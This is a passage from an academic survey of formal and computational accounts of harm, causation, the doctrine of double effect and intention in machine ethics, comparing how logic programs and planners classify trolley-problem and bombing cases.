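A modeller can forbid the shooting by labelling it −1, like the push on the footbridge, but that assumes the shooting is wrong. The modeller can instead split man=dead into man=shot and man=runOver, each labelled −1. The shooting then fails the test, because man=shot no longer occurs in the trial run that omits the shot.

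But finer facts can also make the do-no-harm principle forbid an action that prevents a worse injury. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, when its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than the collision would have. Suppose a planning model has separate facts for the two injuries, bob=hurt and bob=badlyHurt, both with negative labels. The plan ends with bob=hurt if the car steers into the fence, and with bob=badlyHurt if that action is removed. Because removing the action also removes bob=hurt, the principle forbids steering. If one fact covers both injuries, the principle permits it. To get the intuitive answer in both examples, a modeller has to distinguish two ways of dying but not two degrees of injury.

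### Harm compared with a default

Researchers on causation have tried to define harm more carefully, using structural causal models. These models consist of variables and equations, and each equation gives one variable's value in terms of others. To calculate what would have happened if a variable had been different, researchers replace its equation with a fixed value and recalculate the rest. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if changing the event in this way changes the outcome. Lindner and colleagues apply a but-for test to every subset of a plan.

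Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what the agent did with a default action that the analyst chooses. If the actual outcome is y, the harm is the sum, over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, of

P(y* | what actually happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where U is how good the outcome is for the person affected. The maximum ensures that cases in which the default would have been worse do not cancel out cases in which it would have been better.

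The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a rule based only on outcomes ranks them equally. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 causes no harm, because everyone who dies would also have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

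The formula alone does not solve pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. If the default is that Alice does not steal, Bob still loses his clubs to Eve, so the formula gives Alice's theft a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore allow the analyst to ignore some causal paths. If the analyst holds Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, with no theft, Bob would have kept his clubs by default, so Alice has harmed him. Similarly, holding the trolley's effect on the man fixed makes the robot's shot harmful.

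The analyst still has to decide which paths to ignore. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two stories that have identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob because that is the only way to stop Eve from torturing him to death. If Eve's part stays fixed, Alice's act has a harm of 1 in both stories. If Eve is free to react, the harm is 0 in both. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not, so Richens and colleagues use a different calculation for each story. They conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result by choosing which paths to ignore, and that this choice needs a principled justification.

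Their own definition builds the fixing of variables into causation itself. One action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another if switching the action would have switched the outcome while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept the values they actually had. An action then harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
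2. The action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their pre-emption example is Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The case of the man on the track has the same structure. Let shot be 1 if the robot shoots him. Let hit be 1 if the trolley kills him, which requires shot = 0, and let dead be 1 if shot or hit is 1. When the robot shoots, shot = 1, hit = 0 and dead = 1. If we hold hit at its actual value of 0 and change shot to 0, dead becomes 0. The shot therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

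Self-driving Bob is a harder case. If we remove the swerve but hold the collision at its actual value, "did not happen", Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for what they call strict harm, which is that the alternative would not really have left the person worse off. The swerve fails this condition, because without it Bob would have hit the stationary car. The manufacturer can therefore say that the swerve harmed Bob but was justified. Bob can reply that the car could have alerted him instead, and that he would have steered round the obstacle. The dispute is then about which actions belong in the model, because the swerve harmed Bob strictly if the model includes the alert and he is right about his driving.

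In other cases, the default level determines whether there is a harm. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than if the customer had left one. Beckers and colleagues say that not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in a European country where he cannot, even though the equations are the same in both places.

Each group has a good counterexample to the other. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the actual and default actions are identical, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and avoid this result by choosing "no treatment" as the default.

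Their counterexample is a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire only if the officer swims out, and another only if he does not. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the first sharpshooter's behaviour is held fixed at "does not fire" and the officer's is changed to "swims out", the soldier lives. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer has therefore harmed him, although the soldier would have died either way. Because the definition handles pre-emption by holding variables fixed, it can count the failure to attempt an impossible rescue as a harm.

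Both accounts let whoever applies them choose the baseline, and both groups of researchers regard this as an advantage. The do-no-harm principle needs no such choice, since its baselines are always shortened versions of the plan itself. As a result, it can never prohibit a robot nurse from withholding a patient's medicine, whereas Richens and colleagues could make giving the medicine the default action and count the omission as harm.

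### Reading causes from the events themselves

Another approach is to look only at what happened. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses the event calculus, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true over time. Its trolley model puts five people on section 4 of the main track, one on section 3 of the side track and one on a bridge. The agent can push the person on the bridge or switch the train to the side track. The train runs or crashes automatically when the preconditions for that event hold, and if both events are possible, it crashes.

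When the agent pushes the man, the program records the events and their times. The push happens at time 0. The train runs to section 1 and then to section 2, where it hits the man at time 2. The crash kills him and stops the train. The program links events through the facts they start and end and the preconditions those facts satisfy, so it does not have to simulate what would happen without the push.

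In the shooting example, the record would show that the shot ended the man's life at time 0, whatever the trolley did later. But in the rules of Berreby and colleagues, an event counts as ending a fact whenever it has that effect, even if the fact has already ended. Unless the modeller makes being alive a precondition of the crash, the record will also show that the trolley ended his life.

Some causal claims also concern events that never happened. Pushing the man saves the five because a second crash does not occur, but the record contains only events that did occur. Berreby and colleagues therefore define prevention separately in the program, and its output lists the first crash as preventing the second.

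*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) develops the approach with a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Roughly, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without that event. The paper applies the test to two factories, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. Either factory's waste alone is enough to make a lake too polluted for the local treatment plant, which leaves a village without water.

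If both factories start production at the same time, neither is a but-for cause, since the other would have polluted the lake anyway. Under the NESS test, both are causes, because each factory's waste was enough to pollute the lake by itself. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, its waste has already cut off the water when the medicine factory starts, so only the loudspeaker factory is a cause. The do-no-harm principle would permit either factory's plan in both cases, provided the planner's model treats the other factory as an exogenous event.

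Sarmiento and colleagues also criticise programs that compare the initial and final states and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the man on the side track before the trolley turns, such a program attributes his death to the bystander who pulled the lever. The test of Lindner and colleagues avoids this mistake because the man also dies in the trial run without the pull. By the same reasoning, however, the test would clear a robot that shot a man who would have died anyway.

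An event-based account can identify a cause without a default action or default level of well-being, but it still needs some comparison to decide whether causing the outcome made the person worse off. In Bob's case, the record would include the swerve, the fence and the injury, but the program would have to work out separately that the swerve prevented a worse collision.

### How much work a check takes

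Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan under each rule as plans and models grow.

| Rule | What the program must rule out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically bad actions | an action with a negative label | polynomial |
| Do-no-harm | a subset of actions whose removal avoids a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | a set of deleted effects that shows a harm to be a means | co-NP-complete |
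| Double effect | the same, plus some quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | a reachable state with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | any alternative plan that avoids a harm | PSPACE-complete |

A polynomial running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Checking for intrinsically bad actions is especially fast because the program reads each action's label once.

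A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Proving that a plan violates do-no-harm only requires producing one subset and running the plan without it. Proving that a plan is permissible requires showing that no such subset exists, and there may be no quick way to do that. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution.

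The Asimovian check requires finding out whether any plan reaches the goal "this harm is absent". Such a plan may be far longer than the one being examined. This means deciding whether a planning problem has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

To show that do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, Lindner and colleagues turn a famous hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a plan. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. The construction starts with all the variables false and a harm present. The plan then does the following:

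1. For each variable, an action makes it true.
2. For each clause, an action marks it as satisfied if at least one of its three parts holds.
3. An action removes the harm if every clause has its mark.
4. A last action brings the harm back.

The full plan always ends with the harm. To avoid it, the program has to leave out the last action. It also has to choose which variables to keep false, by leaving out their actions, so that every clause holds. In the two-clause example, leaving out the action for x makes both clauses hold, because y satisfies the first and "not x" satisfies the second. The harm is avoidable exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for checking do-no-harm would also solve 3SAT quickly.

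The causal definitions are no easier to test. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which is DP-complete and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP or co-NP. They expect this to matter little in practice because disputes about harm typically involve only a few variables.

Plans can have many more steps than such a dispute has variables. In one of Benninger's Sokoban problems, the shortest plan kills a cat and the best permissible plan takes 22 actions. The planner found the permissible plan in under a second when it tested only plans that reached the goal. It rejected most impermissible plans as soon as it compared them with doing nothing, and the permissible plan ended without any harm, so the planner didn't need to test whether that plan had caused one.

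Benninger then added a train crash that the player could not prevent. Even the good plan now ended with a harm, so the planner had to try all 4,194,304 subsets to establish that the crash was unavoidable. This took between 13 and 15 minutes, compared with 0.003 seconds for an ordinary planner that ignored the cat. The versions that also ran the full subset test on unfinished plans had found no solution after an hour.

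## Telling a means from a side effect

The do-no-harm principle forbids both pulling the lever and pushing the man off the footbridge, whereas the doctrine of double effect is supposed to distinguish between them. A program that applies the doctrine must check whether the goal would still have been achieved without the harm. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a harm from a plan while keeping the rest, but these methods give different results even in simple cases.

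### Deleting the harmful effect

Lindner and colleagues keep the plan's actions but delete the harm from their effects. Let π be a plan whose final state contains the goal fact e. A fact m is a means to e if deleting the effect m from some subset of π's actions and rerunning the plan leaves e false at the end. As in the do-no-harm test, the program skips any action whose precondition fails during the rerun. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits a plan if and only if no negatively labelled fact in its final state is a means to a goal fact.

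In the footbridge model, the only effect of pushing is man=deadOnTrack. If the program deletes this effect, the man stays on the bridge, the trolley kills the five and the goal men=alive fails. His death is therefore a means, and the principle forbids pushing. In the switch model, pulling only moves the lever and the trolley causes the death, so the plan's one action has no deadly effect to delete. The five survive in every trial run, and the principle permits pulling.

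Two examples show why the program has to try different subsets. In the first, a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. Each action has the effect roomIlluminated=true. If the program deletes this effect from only one action, the object is still visible, so it has to delete the effect from both to detect that the illumination was a means.

Deleting every occurrence at once would not always work either. Suppose pressing a switch makes pressed=true, and an exogenous event then toggles a lamp and resets the switch. If a plan presses the switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, but deleting only one changes that state. This second example is less convincing because, if the lamp starts off and the goal is for it to be off, the test classifies pressing the switch as a means, although the plan could have left the switch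 alone.

The new principle forbids only harms that serve the goal, yet it rules out some plans that do-no-harm permits. Lindner and colleagues construct an abstract example. For a more concrete one, suppose an army bombs a town at time 0, and the enemy surrenders at time 1 if the townspeople are dead. An epidemic would have killed them at time 2 anyway. Do-no-harm permits the bombing, because leaving it out saves nobody. But if the program deletes the deaths from the bombing's effects, the townspeople are alive at time 1 and the enemy fights on, so the deaths were a means. The new principle therefore forbids some pre-empted harms that do-no-harm permits.

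### Removing the person

The test in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) removes the victim as well as the death. The paper describes the situation with a set of formulas, Γ, in a logic that combines the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. To test whether a harm f is a means to a later good effect g, the program lists the people and things that f mentions, discards every formula in Γ that mentions any of them, and checks whether g still comes about. If f is "P₃ is dead", the program discards everything about P₃, including where he is standing.

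The formula they print does the opposite of what they describe in words. They write ⊗(Γ, θ) for the formulas in Γ that mention nothing in the list θ, and the test as described should run on that set. The printed definition instead uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which contains only the formulas that mention something in θ. Read literally, it would keep the formulas about the victim and discard all the others. Their examples fit the description in words, so that is the version to assess.

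In their simulations, a trolley is heading for two people at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In the switch scenario, P₃ is on the side track. Without him, diverting the trolley would still save the two, so his death is a side effect. In the push scenario, he lands at position 3 on the main track and stops the trolley. Without him, the two would die, so his death is a means. The theorem prover took 0.49 seconds to reach the first result and 0.055 seconds to reach the second. This test is close to Thomson's question of whether you could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished.

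Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give the example of a bat that breaks a window. The window appears in both the cause and the effect, so the program removes it along with the bat, leaving no window to break.

The test also gives wrong verdicts when a killing removes an obstacle. Moschella mentions a spy who kills his girlfriend because she has found out who he is. Her death is his means of keeping the secret. But if the program discards every formula about her, nobody has found him out and the secret is safe, so it classifies her death as a side effect. It makes the opposite mistake when a plan needs someone's help. Suppose a firefighter closes a gas valve, which saves five people, and dies of his burns. The plan needed him to close the valve, not to die. But if the program discards every formula about him, the valve stays open, so it classifies his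 death as a means. Effect deletion can get both cases right because it removes only the death, not everything about the person.

The result of entity removal also depends on how the modeller writes the laws of the situation. In the footbridge model of Lindner and colleagues, the only rule by which the trolley kills the five is "if man=onBridge, then men=dead". The program would discard this rule because it mentions the man. The five would then survive without him, so his death would count as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this problem by using general laws about how trolleys move.

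### Looking for the harm among the preconditions

The same paper sketches a quicker test for STRIPS planners. An effect e₁ is a means to e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e₂. The program can check this from the list of actions, without trial runs.

In the switch case, no action requires man=dead, so the death correctly counts as a side effect. In the footbridge case, the only action is pushing, and its precondition is man=onBridge. No action requires man=deadOnTrack, so this death also counts as a side effect. Only the trolley's movement depends on the man's body, and that movement is an exogenous event that does not appear in the plan.

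Adding the event to the plan would not be enough, because the event has no precondition, only a conditional effect. Nothing adds men=alive either, because the five were alive from the start. The sketch therefore cannot detect a harm that serves to preserve a good state of affairs.

The sketch can also misclassify a simple murder. Suppose a robot that wants a man's keys kills him and then takes them from his body, an action that requires man=dead and adds keys=held. That single action both needs the death and achieves the goal. The sketch requires the action that needs the death to come before the one that achieves the goal, so on a strict reading the death is a side effect.

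The opposite error occurs when an irrelevant action requires the harm. Suppose the robot that fetches its keys by driving over a sleeping man then calls an ambulance before unlocking the door and leaving. The call has the precondition man=injured, and leaving later adds robot=outside. The sketch therefore classifies the injury as a means of getting out of the house, which it would not do if the robot had left without calling for help. Effect deletion classifies the injury as a side effect, because when the man is unhurt in the trial run, the program skips the call and the robot still gets out.

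Lindner and colleagues make the related criticisms that different actions can contribute to different parts of a goal, and that several actions can together cause an effect that none of them causes alone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the sketch only as preliminary work.

### Counterfactuals in logic programs

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, ask whether the following sentence is true: if the harm E had not occurred, the goal G would not have come about. If it is true, E is a means to G. They write each situation as a set of rules, and their first examples are the two bombers:

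| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| The war ends if the enemy is terrorised. | The war ends if the bombs hit a military target. |
| The enemy is terrorised if civilians die. | The bombs hit a military target if the tactical raid takes place. |
| Civilians die if the bombs hit a civilian target. | Civilians die if the tactical raid takes place. |
| The bombs hit a civilian target if the terror raid takes place. | |

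The program evaluates the sentence in three steps, adapted from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. It first looks for the background facts that explain what happened. In the terror case, the only explanation for the civilian deaths and the end of the war is that the raid took place. It then blocks the rule that makes civilians die, leaving the raid and the hit on the civilian target as they were. Finally, it works out the consequences. In the terror case, the enemy is not terrorised and the war continues, so the deaths were a means, whereas in the tactical case the bombs still hit the military target and the war ends, so the deaths were a side effect.

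In another example, two allied countries carry out the terror bombing together, and either country's victims would be enough to terrorise the enemy. The modeller has to ask what would have happened if neither country had killed anyone, much as the program has to delete both sources of light in the candle example. The modeller chooses this combination by hand, whereas Lindner and colleagues' program searches for it, which takes many more trial runs.

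The table compares the tests on the two trolley cases. The entity-removal verdicts come from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, and the others are based on the models of Lindner and colleagues.

| Test | What the program does | Death in the switch case | Death in the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect deletion (Lindner and colleagues) | deletes the death from some of the plan's actions | side effect | means |
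| Entity removal (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | discards every formula about the victim | side effect | means |
| Precondition check (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | looks for an earlier action that requires the death | side effect | side effect |
| Counterfactual (Pereira and Saptawijaya) | makes the death false, whatever produced it | side effect | means |

### Separating the body from the death

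Effect deletion gives the expected verdict in the footbridge case only because the single value deadOnTrack covers both the man's death and his position. The program cannot delete his death without also putting him back on the bridge. But the man's body stops the trolley because of its weight, which would be the same if he were alive.

A more accurate model has one variable for his position and another for whether he is alive. In this model, pushing him has two effects, position=track and life=dead. The value life=dead is labelled −1, and both positions are neutral.

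| | One variable | Two variables |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of pushing | man=deadOnTrack | position=track, life=dead |
| The trolley kills the five if | man=onBridge | position=bridge |
| Effect that the program deletes | man=deadOnTrack | life=dead |
| The man in the trial run | alive on the bridge | alive on the track |
| The five in the trial run | dead | alive |
| Verdict on his death | means | side effect |

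The story is the same, but the do-no-instrumental-harm principle now permits pushing him. The full double-effect test would still forbid it if the modeller had labelled the act of pushing −1, but then the push would be ruled out by that label instead of by the means test, which was meant to rule it out.

Good modelling practice tends to lead to the second model. Sarmiento and colleagues advise against including deaths in the effects of an action such as pulling a lever, because that makes the action look like shooting someone. They would have the action change the trolley's movement, which then causes the deaths. By the same reasoning, pushing should change only the man's position, and the trolley should kill him. Under Lindner and colleagues' definition, only the effects of the agent's own actions can be deleted, and the death is no longer one of them. It would therefore count as a side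 effect even in a model where only a dead man could stop the trolley.

The counterfactual test has the same weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they then came back to life, her plan would still have worked. We can put this into Pereira and Saptawijaya's program by adding a separate fact, that the civilians seem dead. Hitting the civilian target makes them die and also makes them seem dead, and the enemy is terrorised if they seem dead. If the program now blocks the deaths, the war still ends, so the deaths count as a side effect and terror bombing passes the test.

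Using a permanent marker to record harms that heal causes a related problem. Suppose a robot knocks a guard unconscious to get past him, and he wakes up before the plan ends. The final state does not include guard=unconscious, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle does not cover it. A marker would remain in the final state, but no later step depends on it. Deleting the marker therefore never affects the goal, and the test always classifies the recorded injury as a side effect.

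Splitting a fact is sometimes clearly right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants from a fire at night. People could leave only if they could see, which required the lights to be on. The modellers had labelled lights_on −1, because lighting uses energy, and people_are_safe +10. Their system used a but-for test and prohibited any negative consequence that was a means to a positive one. It ruled out the evacuation because the lights were a means to the rescue.

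The system's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy consumption as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the energy use would be a side effect because it would contribute nothing to the rescue. The same change excuses pushing the man off the bridge. Another solution would be to allow small harms as means, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, surgeons and dentists often cause harm as a means without doing wrong.

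### Attempts to solve the closeness problem

Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Foot illustrated it with cave explorers trapped by rising flood water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They have a stick of dynamite, and might argue that in using it they do not intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this argument but would struggle to explain where to draw the line. More generally, Stuchlik (2021) notes in *The Closeness Problem* that intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent almost never has to intend harm.

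The traditional answer is that anything very close to what an agent strictly intends counts as intended too. A program would need a definition of "very close". It could treat two facts as close if the same action always produces both, and delete them together. In the two-variable footbridge model, the program would then delete position=track along with life=dead, the five would die, and the man's death would again be a means. But the tactical raid also always produces two facts, the hit on the military target and the civilian deaths. If the program deletes both, the war does not end, so this rule would forbid the tactical bombing that the doctrine is supposed to allow.

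Logics of intention have a similar problem. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic is too strong if it makes agents intend everything they know to be equivalent to what they intend. If a bomber intends to destroy a factory and knows that it will be destroyed if and only if a hospital is, such a logic implies that she also intends to destroy the hospital.

Other defenders accept the narrow reading. For Moschella, an agent intends only the end and whatever the agent believes is a necessary means to it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel, and his death is a side effect even though it is practically inseparable from them. On this account, the two-variable model describes the pusher's intention correctly, so something other than that intention must make the push wrong. The narrow reading can even treat the death of someone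 the agent attacks as a side effect. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers a man who defends himself by firing a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range. According to the followers of Aquinas, he may intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that the flames will kill him.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, a victim is harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves him in something that serves the agent's purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge uses his body, so this is direct agency whether or not his death helps. Entity removal resembles Quinn's proposal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation already represents position and death as separate facts, but the death is still classified as a means because removing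 the man also removes his body.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the closeness problem returns. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, so he gets rid of Sam by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off and dies in an accident with a drunk driver. Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose and Sam died as a result, even though Jack did not aim at anything like Sam's death.

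Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the exact aspect of events that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, and the drive was incidental. But this reply also clears the terror bomber, because her purpose was served by the civilians seeming dead. To rule out her act but not Jack's, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful aspect, which is the question he wanted to avoid. Fischer and colleagues also discuss a commander who sends soldiers into a justified battle in which some of them die. Quinn can exclude this case only by adding that direct agency must violate the victim's rights. A program that used entity removal would need a similar exception, and someone would have to write the relevant rights into the model.

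No solution is generally accepted. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the versions of the objection and concludes that a dilemma combining two of them remains unsolved.

A modeller also risks circular reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether we would say that a person who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower intends the workman's death, but deny this of someone who does it to save five people. A modeller may have the same bias. Someone who already thinks that pushing the man is wrong may find it natural to write "dead on the track" as one fact, and the program will then classify his death as a means.

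### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

In Thomson's loop case, the side track leads back to the five, so the plan depends on the trolley hitting the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a survey in which 56% of respondents agreed with Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley.

The tests disagree about this case:

- Entity removal classifies the man's death as a means, because without him the trolley comes round and kills the five.
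- The precondition check classifies it as a side effect, because the plan has only one action and that action does not require the death.
- Effect deletion also classifies it as a side effect, because the trolley kills the man and pulling the lever has no deadly effect to delete.

If the modeller extends effect deletion to exogenous events, the man's death counts as a means when only a dead man can stop the trolley, and as a side effect when any body can, alive or dead.

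Pereira and Saptawijaya's program includes a rule that the five survive if the trolley hits the man. If it had not hit him, they would have died, so the hit is a means and double effect forbids turning the trolley. The verdict depends on testing the hit rather than the death, because if we add a rule that the man dies when hit and block only his death, the five still survive.

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to permit turning the trolley in the loop case. It distinguishes acting *in order that* something happens from acting *because* it will happen. Suppose you open a window to cool a room, but only because a screen will keep the mosquitoes out. You do not open the window in order that the screen stops mosquitoes. Similarly, the bystander can turn the trolley to get it away from the five, but only because the man's body will stop it from coming back. The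 doctrine can permit this even though the harm is necessary to save the five, but it still forbids acting in order to bring the harm about.

Pereira and Saptawijaya implement the distinction by testing a second counterfactual, that the trolley would not have hit the man if nobody had pushed him onto the side track. This counterfactual is false in the loop case because the man was already there, so the program permits turning the trolley. In their variant, the side track is empty and the agent pushes the man onto it after deciding to divert the trolley there. The counterfactual is then true, and the program forbids the plan under both doctrines.

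These verdicts fit Kamm's doctrine, but the program reaches them by checking whether an extra action put the victim in danger. It does not represent the agent's reason for turning the trolley. A bystander who hates the man and turns the trolley to kill him would have the same program, and therefore the same permission. The same check would also permit terror bombing, because nobody moved the civilians into the target area.

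Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through its fourth condition, and that they have produced the first computational simulations of triple effect. The fourth condition requires that bad effects not be used as a means to good ones. In the loop case, their test classifies the man's death as a means, so the condition forbids turning the trolley, which triple effect was designed to permit. The claim that their version subsumes triple effect is defensible only in the weak sense that a stricter doctrine may permit nothing that a looser one forbids. Their simulations cover only the ordinary switch and the push, not the loop.

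Dropping the fourth condition would not produce triple effect either, because the program would then permit the push as well. In the simulations, the switch and push scenarios differ only on that condition. Kamm's doctrine seems to need a different condition, already in the program, that the agent must not intend any bad effect. Both scenarios satisfy it, because the only intention the program derives in either is that the two people on the main track should not die. To permit the loop and forbid the push, the program would also need to represent whether the agent acts in order that the trolley hits the man, or only because it will.

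## Representing intention and culpability

The doctrine of double effect forbids an agent from intending harm, so a program that applies it needs a record of what the agent intends. The simplest approach is to assume that the agent intends only the facts in its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that a STRIPS planner's goal gives its intentions "trivially".

### The goal as the intention

This approach depends on the goal being stated honestly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance.

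Suppose Louis has a robot plant the bomb. If he gives it the goal rufus=dead, the program correctly reports that the robot intends the death. If he writes inheritance=received instead, the death is no longer part of the goal, but a means test would still flag it because the inheritance depends on it. He could also write table=destroyed. The robot might return the same plan, but Rufus's death would be neither part of the goal nor a means to it, so only a comparison of the harm with the benefit could rule out the plan.

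### An operator for intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention separately from the goal. In their logic, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true.

Special operators are used for states of mind because ordinary logic lets a program swap two names for the same thing. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, the program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows the killer is Moe, which contradicts the assumption. The same problem arises with intention. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He intended to kill his uncle but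 did not intend to kill the pedestrian, even though they were the same person.

The program derives an agent's intentions from its duties. An agent intends φ if it knows that it is in a certain situation, it ought to bring about φ in that situation, and it believes that it ought to. In the trolley simulations, the modeller specifies that the agent ought to keep the two people on the main track alive, and from this the program derives the agent's intention to do so. The program cannot derive an intention to kill the third person, so it treats his death as unintended.

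An agent in this system therefore intends to do whatever it knows to be its duty, so the result depends on the duties it was given. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to work out the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that human subjects in experiments are also told to save the people. A second weakness is that failing to prove an intention to harm counts in the agent's favour, so a modeller who leaves out a malicious motive clears the agent.

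Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a utility function cannot replace information about an agent's intentions. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utility function and the same available actions, and each must hit either a person or a dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both cars hit the dog, but only the first complies with the doctrine of double effect.

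Giving the two cars equal utilities is odd, since a car that likes killing dogs would presumably value dead dogs. The example makes more sense if the utility function is an examiner's moral scoring and something else determines what the cars do. The paper also argues that a rational person can value winning a million dollars without intending to win it, because success is so unlikely. This shows that utility alone does not determine what an agent intends, but utility and probability together still might.

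To check a system, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access at every moment to what it intends and what it is forbidden to do. A black box that reveals only its inputs and outputs doesn't provide this access. An examiner could ask it to state its intentions, but would have to trust the answer. A planner qualifies if someone has classified its actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, because its intentions can be read from its goal. A system that only maximises reward has no such goal, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding explicit goal states, which again raises the problem of who writes them.

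### Intention without a written goal

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive intentions from an agent's utilities and the probabilities it assigns. In their account, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Let EU(a) be the expected utility of the chosen action a. For an alternative a′, let EU(a′, O) be its expected utility when the variables in the set O keep the values that a would have given them. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if

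EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O)

for some alternative a′, and no smaller part of O satisfies the inequality.

In the bomb case, Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and −200 if he himself goes to jail. If planting the bomb carries a 10% chance of jail, its expected utility is 100 − 20 = 80. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a version in which Louis gets 50 units for each of the two deaths, so the expected utility of planting the bomb is again 80. The table gives the expected utility of not planting it.

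| Outcome held fixed | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| both die | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so her death is a side effect. In the second version, he would still plant the bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intends both deaths. A test that guaranteed only one outcome at a time would find that he intended neither.

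Writing table=destroyed would not help Louis if the program examined his utilities. But if it examined only the robot's utilities, he could assign positive utility to destroyed tables and zero to dead cousins.

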